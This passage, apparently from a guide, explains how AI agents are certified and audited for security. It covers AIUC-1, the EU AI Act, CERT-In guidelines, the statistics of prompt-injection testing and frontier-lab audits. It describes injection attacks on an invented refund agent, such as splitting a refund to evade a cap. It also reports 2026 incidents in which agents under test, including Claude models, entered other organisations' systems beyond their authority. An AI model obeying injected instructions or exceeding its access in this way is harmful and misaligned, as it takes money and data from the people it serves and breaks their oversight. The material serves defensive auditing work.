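| AIUC-1 | In use, first authorised auditor February 2026 | AIUC, with Schellman as auditor | Test results and company records | Yes, with quarterly tests |
| BSI biometric assessment | Pilot, October 2026 | BSI | Technical documents, quality management, models and data | No attack tests announced |
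| BSI language-model test | Launched October 2026 | BSI | Measured quality of answers | No attack tests announced |
| BSI risk assessment | Launched October 2026 | BSI | Risk management for one product | No attack tests announced |

### What the two certificates reveal about prompt injection

The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is good evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks, keeps a list of them and reviews it. If the certificate covers the agent, prompt injection is probably on that list, perhaps with an entry like "likelihood medium, filter installed, remaining risk accepted". An auditor can confirm that the filter was installed and that the right manager signed the entry, but the shop still wouldn't know whether the lamp email works on the agent.

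The AIUC-1 certificate comes much closer to showing whether an AI system has a flaw that an email triggers only one time in fifty, because a tester who sends that email a thousand times will almost certainly find the flaw.

However, an attacker may still have a good chance of succeeding against an agent with a perfect result. Suppose, as an invented example, that AIUC sends the agent 1,000 injection attempts and every one fails. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Both calculations use the same formula, so a perfect result on any number of attempts cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that an attacker who makes the same number would have a 95% chance of getting through.

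That calculation favors the vendor because it assumes that the attacker's emails resemble the tester's, but a real attacker can study the agent and write something new. The "thousands" of scenarios in AIUC-1 also cover other risks, such as invented facts, so fewer of them test prompt injection. If the vendor switches to a new model the week after a test, the certificate can remain on the website for nearly three months before the next test.

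The shop's own setup also matters, because AIUC may have tested an agent that could only draft replies, while the shop plans to let it issue refunds.

Biometric Update suggests that buyers ask what is being assessed, against which requirements, by whom, and for what purposes others will recognise the certificate. The shop needs more detail about prompt injection, so it should ask the vendor for the test report and check which version was tested, which tools were connected to it, how many times each attack was tried and how many tries succeeded. It should keep its $50 cap on automatic refunds whatever the report contains.

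If the shop can have only one of the two certificates, AIUC-1 is more useful for this threat, while ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful for judging whether the vendor will still be looking after the agent in two years. Neither certificate covers the company that trained the underlying model, whose security has to be audited separately.

### The European route

In the European Union, some AI systems will need more than a voluntary certificate. The AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and identifying people by their faces. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the law's requirements.

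Security is one of those requirements. Under Article 15 of the Act, a high-risk system must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The Act mentions data poisoning and inputs designed to cause model errors, but not prompt injection by name. Agent Certified, an anonymous guide to certifying agents, counts prompt injection among these vulnerabilities. The guide has little authority, but its reading seems right, since an email containing injected instructions alters what the agent does.

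The shop's refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, so none of these rules would apply to it. If the shop used the same agent to sort job applications, the rules probably would apply.

Even then, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the provider would check its own quality management and technical documents and declare that the system conforms. Outside assessment matters mainly for biometric systems. In such an assessment, a notified body, which is an organisation designated by a member state for the task, examines the provider's documents and quality management and, where necessary, the model and its data.

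BSI's biometric scheme follows this procedure, but BSI was still seeking designation when it launched the pilot. Until BSI is designated, customers can use the scheme only to prepare for the formal assessment. The German testing company DEKRA was slightly further along because the Dutch accreditation body accredited it for the same work in March 2026, but DEKRA had not announced its designation either. Accreditation alone does not give it the legal authority to carry out the formal assessment.

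The EU has postponed the AI Act's deadline for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because of a lack of harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general duties into technical requirements. Once the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. A provider of biometric systems that fully applies the harmonised standards may also choose self-assessment instead of assessment by a notified body.

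The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards through their joint committee, JTC 21. They missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and in May 2026 ETSI still said the committee's standards "will underpin" the Act.

EN 304 223 is labelled a European Standard, not a harmonised one, so following it brings no legal presumption of conformity with the Act. ETSI describes it as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions and has published a document comparing the two. It is probably still the best preparation available, because ETSI worked with JTC 21's experts on it and a provider will need most of the same evidence later.

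### A count of weaknesses in three frameworks

So far, the argument that compliance falls short of security has rested on how the schemes work. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to measure the shortfall. Its best-known result is that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. This percentage does not measure how much protection the framework provides.

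Five researchers read three documents line by line: the NIST framework, a data-protection toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Each looked for "security concerns", meaning advice that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They found 136, many of them about vague wording, such as "acceptable limits", which the NIST text never defines. They then rated how likely each concern was to cause harm and how bad the harm would be.

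Four industry experts reviewed a selection of the concerns, with priority given to the serious ones, and a concern was kept if at least three of them accepted it. Agreement among the researchers was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so their list of vague passages probably reflects more than one person's opinion.

The 69.23% is the share of the concerns found that the researchers rated high or extremely high. A document with only two concerns, both rated that high, would score 100%, while one with a hundred concerns, fifty of them rated that high, would score 50% and appear safer.

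The published percentages also disagree with the paper's own counts:

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

The paper rates risk with both a matrix and a numerical score, which may explain some of the difference. Its discussion section gives another figure for NIST, 56.41%, and one of its tables swaps the NIST and ALTAI counts. If the counts above are right, the three documents are nearly equal, and there is no basis for ranking the ICO toolkit last.

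A deeper problem is that none of the three texts is a security standard. The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect personal data, and the EU wrote ALTAI to promote trustworthy AI. The researchers acknowledge this and say they chose the texts because organisations use them as security guides anyway. But they invented the metrics themselves, and nobody has tested whether worse scores go with more break-ins. Several of their example incidents, such as Britain's 2020 dispute over exam grades set by an algorithm, involved no attackers.

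The study suggests that a company following general guidance on responsible AI will often have to decide for itself what "appropriate" security means.

### Too many frameworks, or too soon for one

Elad Schulman, who runs the AI security company Lasso Security, argues in SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short* that AI security frameworks define AI differently, require different controls and are mostly voluntary. He wants a universal standard with a certification process. His company would probably benefit from one, but his criticism has some merit. A vendor selling in Europe and America may have to describe the same filter in four questionnaires, and the buyer has to work out how the answers compare.

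AI security frameworks duplicate each other less than their number suggests. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 examine different things, so a vendor could sensibly hold both. Most of the duplication is among the lists of controls, where NIST alone has two projects under way. The organisations involved are reducing it by publishing tables that match one list to another, as ETSI has done for NIST's draft profile and Singapore's guidelines.

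A single standard could also be set too early. Suppose that in 2024 regulators had required every agent to resist a fixed set of 500 malicious prompts. Vendors would have trained their models to refuse those prompts, every product would have passed, and attackers would have written new ones. Updating the set would then have meant revising a text that laws and contracts already cited. Developing a standard can be slow even when it has no legal force. NIST began its overlays project in the summer of 2025, and its overlay for agents may not be final until the end of 2027.

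Schulman's list of what a universal standard needs includes committed leaders, auditable controls, practical guidance and a role for humans, but not testing the system by attacking it. A standard based on that list could unify the paperwork and still leave the shop just as unsure about the lamp email. It might even make matters worse, because certificates tend to increase trust regardless of what they cover. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them.

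A standard risks locking in weak tests mainly when it specifies the attacks and the pass mark. Standardising the test report is much less risky. Every tester could state which version of the agent it attacked, which tools were connected, how many times it tried each attack, how often each attack succeeded and whether it could adapt its attacks to the agent's replies. Testers could then change the attacks every month without anyone rewriting the standard, and the shop could compare two vendors on the same terms.

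## Carrying out a security audit of an AI system

Suppose the shop keeps its own email agent after all and hires an outside auditor to examine it. On 4 November 2026 India's national cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), published a procedure for such audits, the AI Security Auditing Guidelines. The 107-page document covers AI systems that organisations build, buy or run in India, and foreign systems that process Indian data or serve Indian users. It would cover a European shop with customers in Mumbai, even though the shop only rents its model.

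It is unclear whether the shop would have to comply. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that the guidelines do not give a legal basis, a start date or a penalty. By contrast, CERT-In's general policy for security audits, *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), cites the Information Technology Act and binds both auditors and the organisations they audit. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* reports that the new guidelines bind only "empanelled" auditors, the firms on CERT-In's approved list. An unnamed official told the newspaper that the guidelines are for those auditors to use.

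Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* points out that the general policy also lists audits of AI systems in its scope. An auditor of the email agent in India therefore has binding rules on how to behave and a newer text on what to examine, though it is unclear whether the newer text is binding.

### Scope and inventory

The auditor first writes down what the system is for, what it may and may not do, how its parts connect and who supplies them. CERT-In wants the audit to document all of this, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*.

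The main tool for this step is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets, prompts, tools and software that a system relies on. CERT-In had already issued technical guidance on such lists. The new guidelines make the list something an auditor checks for every AI system in production, with more detail for complex or risky systems. The shop's might look like this:

| Part | What the list should record | Who can confirm it |
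|---|---|---|
| Language model | Exact version and the date of the last change | The developer |
| Training data | Sources and checks for tampering | The developer |
| Standing instructions | Full text and every edit | The shop |
| Policy folder | Each document, who added it and when | The shop |
| Connector | Version, software libraries and permissions | Its maker and the shop |
| Customer database and payment system | What the agent's account can read or change | The shop |

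The shop will struggle with the entries only the developer can confirm. In separate recommendations, CERT-In asks technology suppliers to give Indian customers an AI bill of materials and keep it up to date. If the developer refuses, the auditor should write "unknown" in the report instead of deleting the row.

An inventory based on interviews will also miss tools that nobody admits to using. For example, a customer-service employee might paste complaints into a personal chatbot account, so the auditor should compare the list with network logs and expense claims. *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, an article in The Quint by cybersecurity specialist Subimal Bhattacharjee, cites an IBM study which found that unapproved AI tools, where present, added 17.9 million rupees to the cost of an Indian breach, or about 7% of the average. The comparison doesn't prove that the tools caused the extra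 cost, since companies that overlook them may be careless in other ways.

Narrowing the scope is also the easiest way to weaken an audit. If the shop excludes the payment system because a bank supplies it, the auditor cannot find out whether the agent can exceed its refund limit. The report would still be titled "Security audit of the email agent", which does not show that the payment system was left out.

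### The risk tier

CERT-In's guidelines sort AI systems into low, moderate, high and critical tiers. The organisation scores each system from one to four on eight factors. Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), an article that also promotes compliance software, gives the fullest public account of the method. It names seven of the factors, but neither it nor the press reports give the formula that turns the scores into a tier. The scores below therefore only illustrate how an auditor might rate the email agent and cannot be converted into a tier.

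| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of possible harm | 3 | An attacker could order large refunds and read customer records |
| Autonomy | 3 | The agent issues refunds without a person approving each one |
| Sensitivity of the data | 2 | Names, addresses and purchases, but no health records |
| Scale of impact | 2 | The customers of one shop |
| Exposure | 4 | Any stranger can send it an email |
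| Reversibility | 3 | The shop may recover a refund but not a leaked record |
| Ability to assess the system | 3 | The shop cannot inspect the model it rents |
| Eighth factor | Not scored | Not named in the public accounts |

The score for seriousness stays at 3 even though automatic refunds stop at $50, because the scores measure inherent risk, meaning the risk before counting any protections. A control does not automatically justify a lower tier. This rule is sensible because the auditor has not yet tested the cap, and a shop that could lower its tier by describing its own protections might escape the audit that would have checked them. Missing information does not justify a low score either, so the shop cannot lower its score by knowing little about its model.

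Some characteristics can raise the tier regardless of the total score. Legal 500 gives two: privileged access to production environments (the live systems a business runs on), and the lack of a reliable way to stop the system, roll it back or put it into a safe state.

Whether the agent has privileged access depends on how the shop set up the connector. If the connector logs into the customer database as an administrator, the tier should go up. If its account can only open the record of the customer who wrote the email and issue refunds up to $50, the rule probably doesn't apply, though a strict auditor could still argue that any ability to pay out money from a live system is privileged. The shop should narrow the account's permissions regardless, and doing so would settle most of this argument.

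Even if somebody at the shop knows how to disconnect the agent, the auditor should test this with twenty test refunds waiting in the queue. If the payment system still sends them after the agent is off, the shop doesn't have a reliable way to stop it, and the tier should rise.

The tier decides who does the audit:

| Tier | Who examines the system | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The organisation itself | Self-assessment or basic internal review |
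| Moderate | An empanelled auditor | Audit at least once a year, formal documentation |
| High | An empanelled auditor | Fuller risk and impact assessment, security testing |
| Critical | An empanelled auditor | Continuous monitoring, red-team exercise every year |

Small firms and start-ups get no relief for high or critical systems. According to The Quint, risk may also justify auditing systems in the moderate tier and above every six months.

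The boundary between low and moderate matters most because it determines whether a company examines itself or has an outsider do it. Auditors must check the organisation's own rating, and if theirs is higher, it replaces the organisation's. But Bhattacharjee notes that an outside auditor may never examine a system that its owner rates low, so nobody would correct the rating. He suggests that CERT-In publish sample ratings, which would at least make an implausible score easier to recognise.

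The Indian government counted 237 empanelled auditors in March 2026, but CERT-In has not said how many of them can audit AI.

### Criteria and evidence

The guidelines divide the audit into nine domains:

- who governs the system and answers for it
- how the organisation collects, checks and protects data
- risks that come from the model itself
- fairness, including bias against particular groups
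- explainability, or whether people can understand how the system reaches its results
- security against attackers
- monitoring after launch, including gradual changes in the model's behaviour
- oversight by people
- suppliers of AI components and services

Aryan reports in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* that all nine apply in every tier, but The Quint says low-risk systems need to cover only governance and security.

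Covering so many domains leaves less time to test whether strangers can hijack the agent. An auditor with nine days who gives each domain equal time has one day for attacks. Fairness and explainability also need different specialists than security does. A statistician who could check whether the agent refuses more refunds to customers who write poor English may know nothing about prompt injection. The shop should ask how many days the auditor will spend on each domain and who will do the work.

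A domain is also too broad to test. The auditor has to turn it into statements that can be true or false, perhaps with the help of a standard such as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. For human oversight, one such statement could be "A person approves every refund above $50". The auditor could collect four kinds of evidence for it:

1. A signed policy that requires the approval.
2. The payment system's settings, which show whether it enforces the limit.
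3. A list of every refund above $50 in the past three months, with the name of the person who approved it.
4. A test in which an email persuades the agent to refund $100 for one lamp as two payments of $50.

The policy is the weakest evidence because it shows only what the shop intended. The settings and the list could both be correct even if the agent splits a refund that exceeds the limit into payments that don't, so only the test would expose that flaw.

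Under CERT-In's general policy, audit evidence can include documents, logs and observations, provided that they are accurate, relevant and sufficient and that the auditor attaches them to the report. The word "sufficient" leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement. The Cloud Security Alliance has published more specific guides for different roles. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers companies that build an application on top of a model, as the shop did. The auditor asks them for assurance reports, red-team records and proof of yearly audits, among other things. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* would fit better if the shop had bought a finished agent. That audit includes checking whether contracts with AI vendors specify who is liable.

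Much of this is still paperwork. An auditor can read a red-team record without learning whether the attacks in it were any good. A report based only on paperwork is fairly easy to recognise, because it cites policies, interviews and approval dates but not how many attacks anyone tried against which version. CERT-In's general policy also discourages the opposite shortcut of running automated tools without any manual testing. A scanner may find an outdated library in the connector, but it is unlikely to find an attack that involves splitting a refund.

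### Testing the agent and the people watching it

The tests should cover both the model and the ordinary software around it. In October 2026 CERT-In warned that AI agents under evaluation had exceeded their authority and entered the systems of Indian organisations. According to The Quint, the agents used exposed credentials and cloud accounts with too many permissions. The Indian Express reports that one company had stored its passwords in plain text. An audit limited to adversarial prompts would have missed these weaknesses.

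Autonomous AI agents accessed the live systems of Indian organisations, and none of the affected organisations noticed. They learned of it from the companies that provided the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026). Bhattacharjee concludes that audits must test detection first, because CERT-In's six-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts only when somebody notices it.

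With the owner's permission, the auditor can test detection by attacking the agent without warning the staff who monitor it, in a way that cannot harm real customers. The report should then state how many attacks succeeded, how many of those appear in the logs and how many a person noticed. CERT-In wants organisations to keep logs for 180 days and to synchronise the clocks of all AI components. If the clocks of the mailbox and the payment system differ by ten minutes on a busy afternoon, nobody can tell which email caused which refund.

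### What a clean test proves

Suppose the auditor makes 300 attempts to trigger an unauthorised refund and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore report, at 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 1%.

That statement means only that an agent with a rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, let alone that the agent is safe.

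An agent can still be easy to rob when its true rate is well below the 1% bound. If the true success rate of attacks is 0.1%, all 300 attempts will fail in about 74% of audits. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts against the same agent will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so 1,000 attempts is not unusual.

The table shows how much testing it takes to change this conclusion. The last column gives figures for the case where the true rate is as high as the test result allows.

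| Failed attempts, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

A shop could run 30,000 automated attempts on a test copy of the agent, but the arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, like rolls of the same die. Real attacks don't meet this assumption, because an auditor's attempts are usually variations on a smaller number of ideas.

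If one wording in fifty always works on the agent and the rest never do, an auditor who tries 300 different wordings will almost certainly find one that works. An auditor who tries 30 wordings ten times each will miss the flaw about 55% of the time (0.98 to the power of 30), because repeating a wording that never works adds nothing. Both could truthfully report 300 attempts. However, trying every wording only once misses attacks that work only occasionally. The report should therefore give the number of different attacks and the number of repeats separately.

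Adaptive attackers break the assumption more seriously because they learn from each failure. If the agent replies that it can refund only items that arrived broken, the next email will describe a broken item. Suppose the attacker starts at a success rate of 0.1% and doubles it after every hundred attempts. After 500 attempts, the probability of at least one success is about 96%, compared with 39% if the attacker learns nothing. The doubling is invented, but learning can raise the success rate and won't lower it, since an attacker who learns nothing useful can always go back to the original email.

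Repeating a fixed list of attacks more times cannot solve this problem, because the list does not contain the emails that attackers will write later. The audit needs to include people or programs that read the agent's replies and change their attacks accordingly. Even then, the result only shows what those testers could do in the time they had, and a better attacker could do more.

### How much the auditor can see

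The auditor's access also changes what the same 300 attempts can reveal. Suppose the model obeys a hidden order in one email out of fifty, but each order asks for an $80 refund, which the payment system blocks because it exceeds the cap. An auditor who has only the public email address sees 300 failed attacks, but one who can read the logs sees that the model tried to pay the attacker about six times, and can warn the shop that raising the cap to $100 would be dangerous.

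With a private copy of the agent, the auditor can also test each protection separately. Suppose that a filter lets through 5% of malicious emails and that the model obeys 2% of the ones it receives. The combined rate is 0.1%, so 300 attempts from outside will usually all fail. If the auditor instead sends 300 malicious emails to the filter alone and another 300 to the model with the filter switched off, about fifteen get through the filter and the model obeys about six. Multiplying the two rates gives a reasonable first estimate of 0.1% after 600 attempts, whereas an outside test would need about 3,000 attempts to expect even three successes.

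The multiplication could still understate the danger because it assumes that emails that fool the filter are no more likely than others to fool the model. An attacker will look for emails that fool both.

| Access | What it adds for the email agent | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public email address | The view of an ordinary attacker | Blocked attempts, hidden instructions, excessive permissions |
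| Logs, instructions and policy folder | Blocked attempts and poisoned documents | How each protection performs alone |
| A test copy with adjustable settings | Separate tests of the filter, the model and the cap | Flaws that the developer trained into the model |
| Model weights and training data | A chance to look for trojans and poisoned data | Flaws that nobody knows how to look for |

An outside test is cheap, exposes no secrets to the auditor, and checks the agent as customers encounter it. But it is a poor imitation of a patient attacker, who may spend months learning what the auditor could have read in an afternoon with inside access. A report has this limitation if its only evidence is emails sent and replies received, with no log extracts, settings or list of blocked actions.

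The shop can give the auditor access to its own logs and settings, but not to the developer's weights. Bhattacharjee recommends contracts that secure audit rights, notices of changes and prompt incident alerts. He also wants CERT-In to accept audits at the vendor's level, so that a thousand users of one chatbot don't each have to commission a review. Such an audit would work well for the model they share, but it would not reveal that the shop gave its connector an administrator's password. Legal 500 similarly warns that a vendor's report does not replace understanding the buyer's own deployment.

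### Rating the findings and giving an opinion

CERT-In's general policy requires auditors to score each vulnerability with CVSS and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit the vulnerability in the real world.

CVSS and EPSS both fit the lamp email badly. CVSS version 3.1 rates the complexity of an attack as low or high. The lamp email needs no password and no help from staff. If its only effect is a small unauthorised change to the shop's payment records, it scores 5.3 (medium) with low complexity and 3.7 (low) with high complexity. Either rating could be justified for an email that works once in fifty attempts. Its success depends on luck that the attacker does not control, which suggests high complexity, but the attacker can send it fifty times, which suggests low. EPSS does not help because it covers only vulnerabilities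 with CVE identifiers, and the shop's combination of model, instructions and connector is unlikely to have one.

The auditor should still enter the CVSS score where the policy requires it, but the success rate and the possible loss will be more useful to the shop. A manager who reads "Succeeded 6 times in 300, maximum loss $50 each time, no daily limit" can see that the shop needs a daily limit.

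Under the AI guidelines, two or more critical problems, or an unsatisfactory opinion from the auditor, lead to a new audit within three months. The count is easy to manipulate. An auditor could count ten wordings that produce the same unauthorised refund as ten findings or as one, and a friendly auditor could combine two critical problems under a single heading. If "critical" means a CVSS score of 9 or above, as it usually does, the lamp email would never count towards the limit. The auditor's overall opinion is therefore the more important safeguard, and it should be unsatisfactory if strangers can repeatedly take money from the shop, even when each finding has a moderate score.

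An audit opinion should also be narrow, covering only the version the auditor tested, with the tools and limits in place at the time, and only the attacks the auditor tried. No number of failed attacks can support the much broader claim that "the agent is secure against prompt injection."

### Re-testing after repairs and changes

After the shop makes its repairs, the auditor tests again and issues a closure report, as CERT-In's general policy calls it, confirming that the shop has dealt with every finding. For an ordinary bug, repeating the original attack once is often enough. If an attack used to work one time in fifty, it has to fail about 149 times in a row before the auditor can conclude, at 95% confidence, that its success rate has fallen below 2%. The auditor also has to reword the email, because the shop may have only blocked the original sentence.

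The agent will keep changing after the closure report. According to Mondaq's *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines*, CERT-In's general policy requires a new audit after a major change but not after a minor one. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model because the size of an update does not show how it will affect security. The developer may regard an update as minor because it fixes a few arithmetic errors, while the same update makes the model slightly more willing to follow instructions in a customer's email.

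The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* has auditors check whether the provider's policies specify what triggers an audit. The shop could set its own rule to rerun a saved set of several hundred attacks whenever an entry in the AI bill of materials changes. The set should include every attack that has ever worked. This automated run costs much less than a new audit, and a worse result than last time would be a good reason to call the auditor back.

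A later reader of the report can make a simpler check by comparing its bill of materials with the current one. If the model version, instructions or permissions differ, the tests were run on an earlier version of the agent. If the report doesn't record these details, the reader can't tell which version was tested.

### Who pays the auditor

The shop chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep the shop happy. CERT-In's general policy limits the most obvious abuses by forbidding payment that depends on the outcome of the audit or on the approval of a closure report. The policy also treats a firm as having a conflict of interest if it audits controls it installed or a system it is responsible for repairing, and requires the firm to disclose and manage the conflict.

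Under these rules, auditors can still hope to be hired again. The policy recommends contracts of two to three years for auditing critical or widely used applications. A longer contract could let an auditor report bad news in the first year without losing the second year's work, but it is also worth more, so the auditor may become more lenient as renewal approaches.

Pressure on an auditor rarely shows in the final report, so a customer or regulator should look at how the report was produced. Warning signs include a scope that shrank after the first findings, severity ratings that fell between the draft and the final version, and an auditor who also sells the filter the report recommends. Any of these can occur in an honest audit. For instance, a rating may fall because the audited company proved the auditor wrong, but then the working notes should contain the proof.

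Bhattacharjee wants CERT-In to run random checks and publish anonymised compliance figures every year, because companies may otherwise pay for the certificate and neglect security. A random check of an AI audit could take fairly little work. CERT-In could rerun some of the attacks listed in the audit report against the same version of the agent and compare the results.

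## Auditing the companies that build frontier models

The auditor of the shop's email agent could read its logs and settings, but had to write "unknown" beside anything that only the model's developer could confirm. Someone else has to audit the developer. That audit has to cover more than the model customers use, because a frontier developer (a company that trains some of the most capable AI models) can also cause harm with models it has never sold.

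Suppose the developer of the shop's model also has a stronger, unreleased model. Its engineers use this model to write the company's own software, and it can change internal code and start jobs on the computers that train new models. Forty employees can copy the weights of both models. An auditor could send the public model 30,000 malicious emails without learning anything about the unreleased model or the forty employees. If one of those employees sold the weights, the buyer could run the model without the filters the auditor had tested.

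*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI developers. The paper describes four ways to make the error. An auditor may pick the company's best-behaved product, or test a configuration that the company later changes. Two parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, such as a model that writes code and a tool that runs it without asking for approval. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed.

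Incidents in 2026 support the argument. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta also reported incidents during testing. An audit of the products on sale would probably not have covered those test environments.

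Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal a model that the company left off its list of models. If the listed models account for only 7,000 of the 10,000 chips that ran last month, the auditor should ask what the other 3,000 were doing. Decision records help the auditor check the company's safety claims. If the company claims that it never releases a model without the security team's approval, the auditor can compare the dates of approvals and releases, then ask the security staff in private whether anybody has overruled them.

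### How strong an attacker the company can stop

The best-known scale for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) depend on which attackers a company can probably stop. The report covers 38 ways to attack weights, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The last column of the table draws on Gekker and colleagues' description of the red teams that companies can hire.

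| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Can it hire a red team that strong? |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Yes |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Generally, though often at a high price |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, mostly run by states | For some of these attackers |
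| SL5 | The same organisations' top-priority operations | No |

To place a company on this scale, an auditor would have to find out how many copies of the weights exist, who can read them, how the company vets those people and how an outsider might reach the machines. The auditor would need to check staff records and system settings and visit data centres. No agreed procedure exists for this. Gekker and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the RAND report, write that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to check compliance with frameworks like this one.

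A reader can have some confidence in a finding of SL2, because the auditor can hire people with the attackers' skills to test the company's defenses. A finding of SL5, the top level, would be closer to an informed guess. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to write requirements for that level, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. An auditor is unlikely to know those attackers' methods, and a company that has never noticed a theft may have missed one.

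Developers don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top level, so he presumably thinks companies won't get there soon by themselves.

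Like model weights, research know-how, such as a better way of training a model, is worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to this know-how and lists 44 ways it can leak. An engineer can reveal some of it in a short conversation, which an auditor who checks only file permissions will miss.

### How sure the auditor can be

A security level (SL) describes a company's defences, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how far a reader can trust the audit. An auditor could be very sure that a company has reached only SL2, or could report that it seems to be at SL4 after spending three weeks reading the company's own documents.

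| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Anything the company hides, and gaps between its documents and its practice |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, security documents, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs |
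| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, including its weights, and any system, record or employee, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident hardware records, several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

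The paper calls its cost figures loose estimates.

In the invented example, the company tells an AAL-1 auditor that forty employees can copy the weights, and the auditor mostly has to believe it. At AAL-2, the auditor compares a sample of access records with the company's list and interviews some of the forty. That would probably expose sloppy record-keeping, but if the company left a server off its inventory, a sample drawn from that inventory would miss it. An AAL-3 auditor can open any system and watch access to the weights as it happens. An AAL-4 auditor would also account for the possibility that the company had tampered with the monitoring.

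Brundage and colleagues say that if a developer refuses without good reason to show the auditor something, the auditor should assume the worst about it, as financial auditors may do. Otherwise, a company could improve its audit result by hiding its worst system.

So far this is mostly a plan. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

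The paper gives no evidence that an AAL-2 audit finds more real problems than an AAL-1 audit, though that seems likely. It recommends measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations could gain work if companies adopted the scheme. But the paper proposes limits on auditors' income, shareholdings and job changes that would make auditors' business harder.

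### Attacks with permission

Most of the auditing projects that Gekker and colleagues propose involve attacking the company or testing its controls directly, because interviews and records cannot show whether a capable thief would get in.

Their most detailed proposal is for red-team specifications that match the strength of the attacker. No team for hire has the skills of a top state agency, so the company would give the team a head start by providing an insider's login, entry to the building, full knowledge of the systems and the network access a state might gain through a software flaw nobody else knows about. If the team still cannot reach the weights, that is decent evidence that the inner defences work, but it doesn't show how hard it would be for a real attacker to gain the access the team was given.

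Gekker and colleagues want the specifications for red-team exercises to state budgets, staffing and permitted tactics, including malware and deceiving employees. Otherwise a company can hire two people for a week, forbid them to test any important systems and still claim that it passed. The specifications would also set deadlines for repairs (two weeks for urgent flaws, for example) and require a second attack to check that the repairs work.

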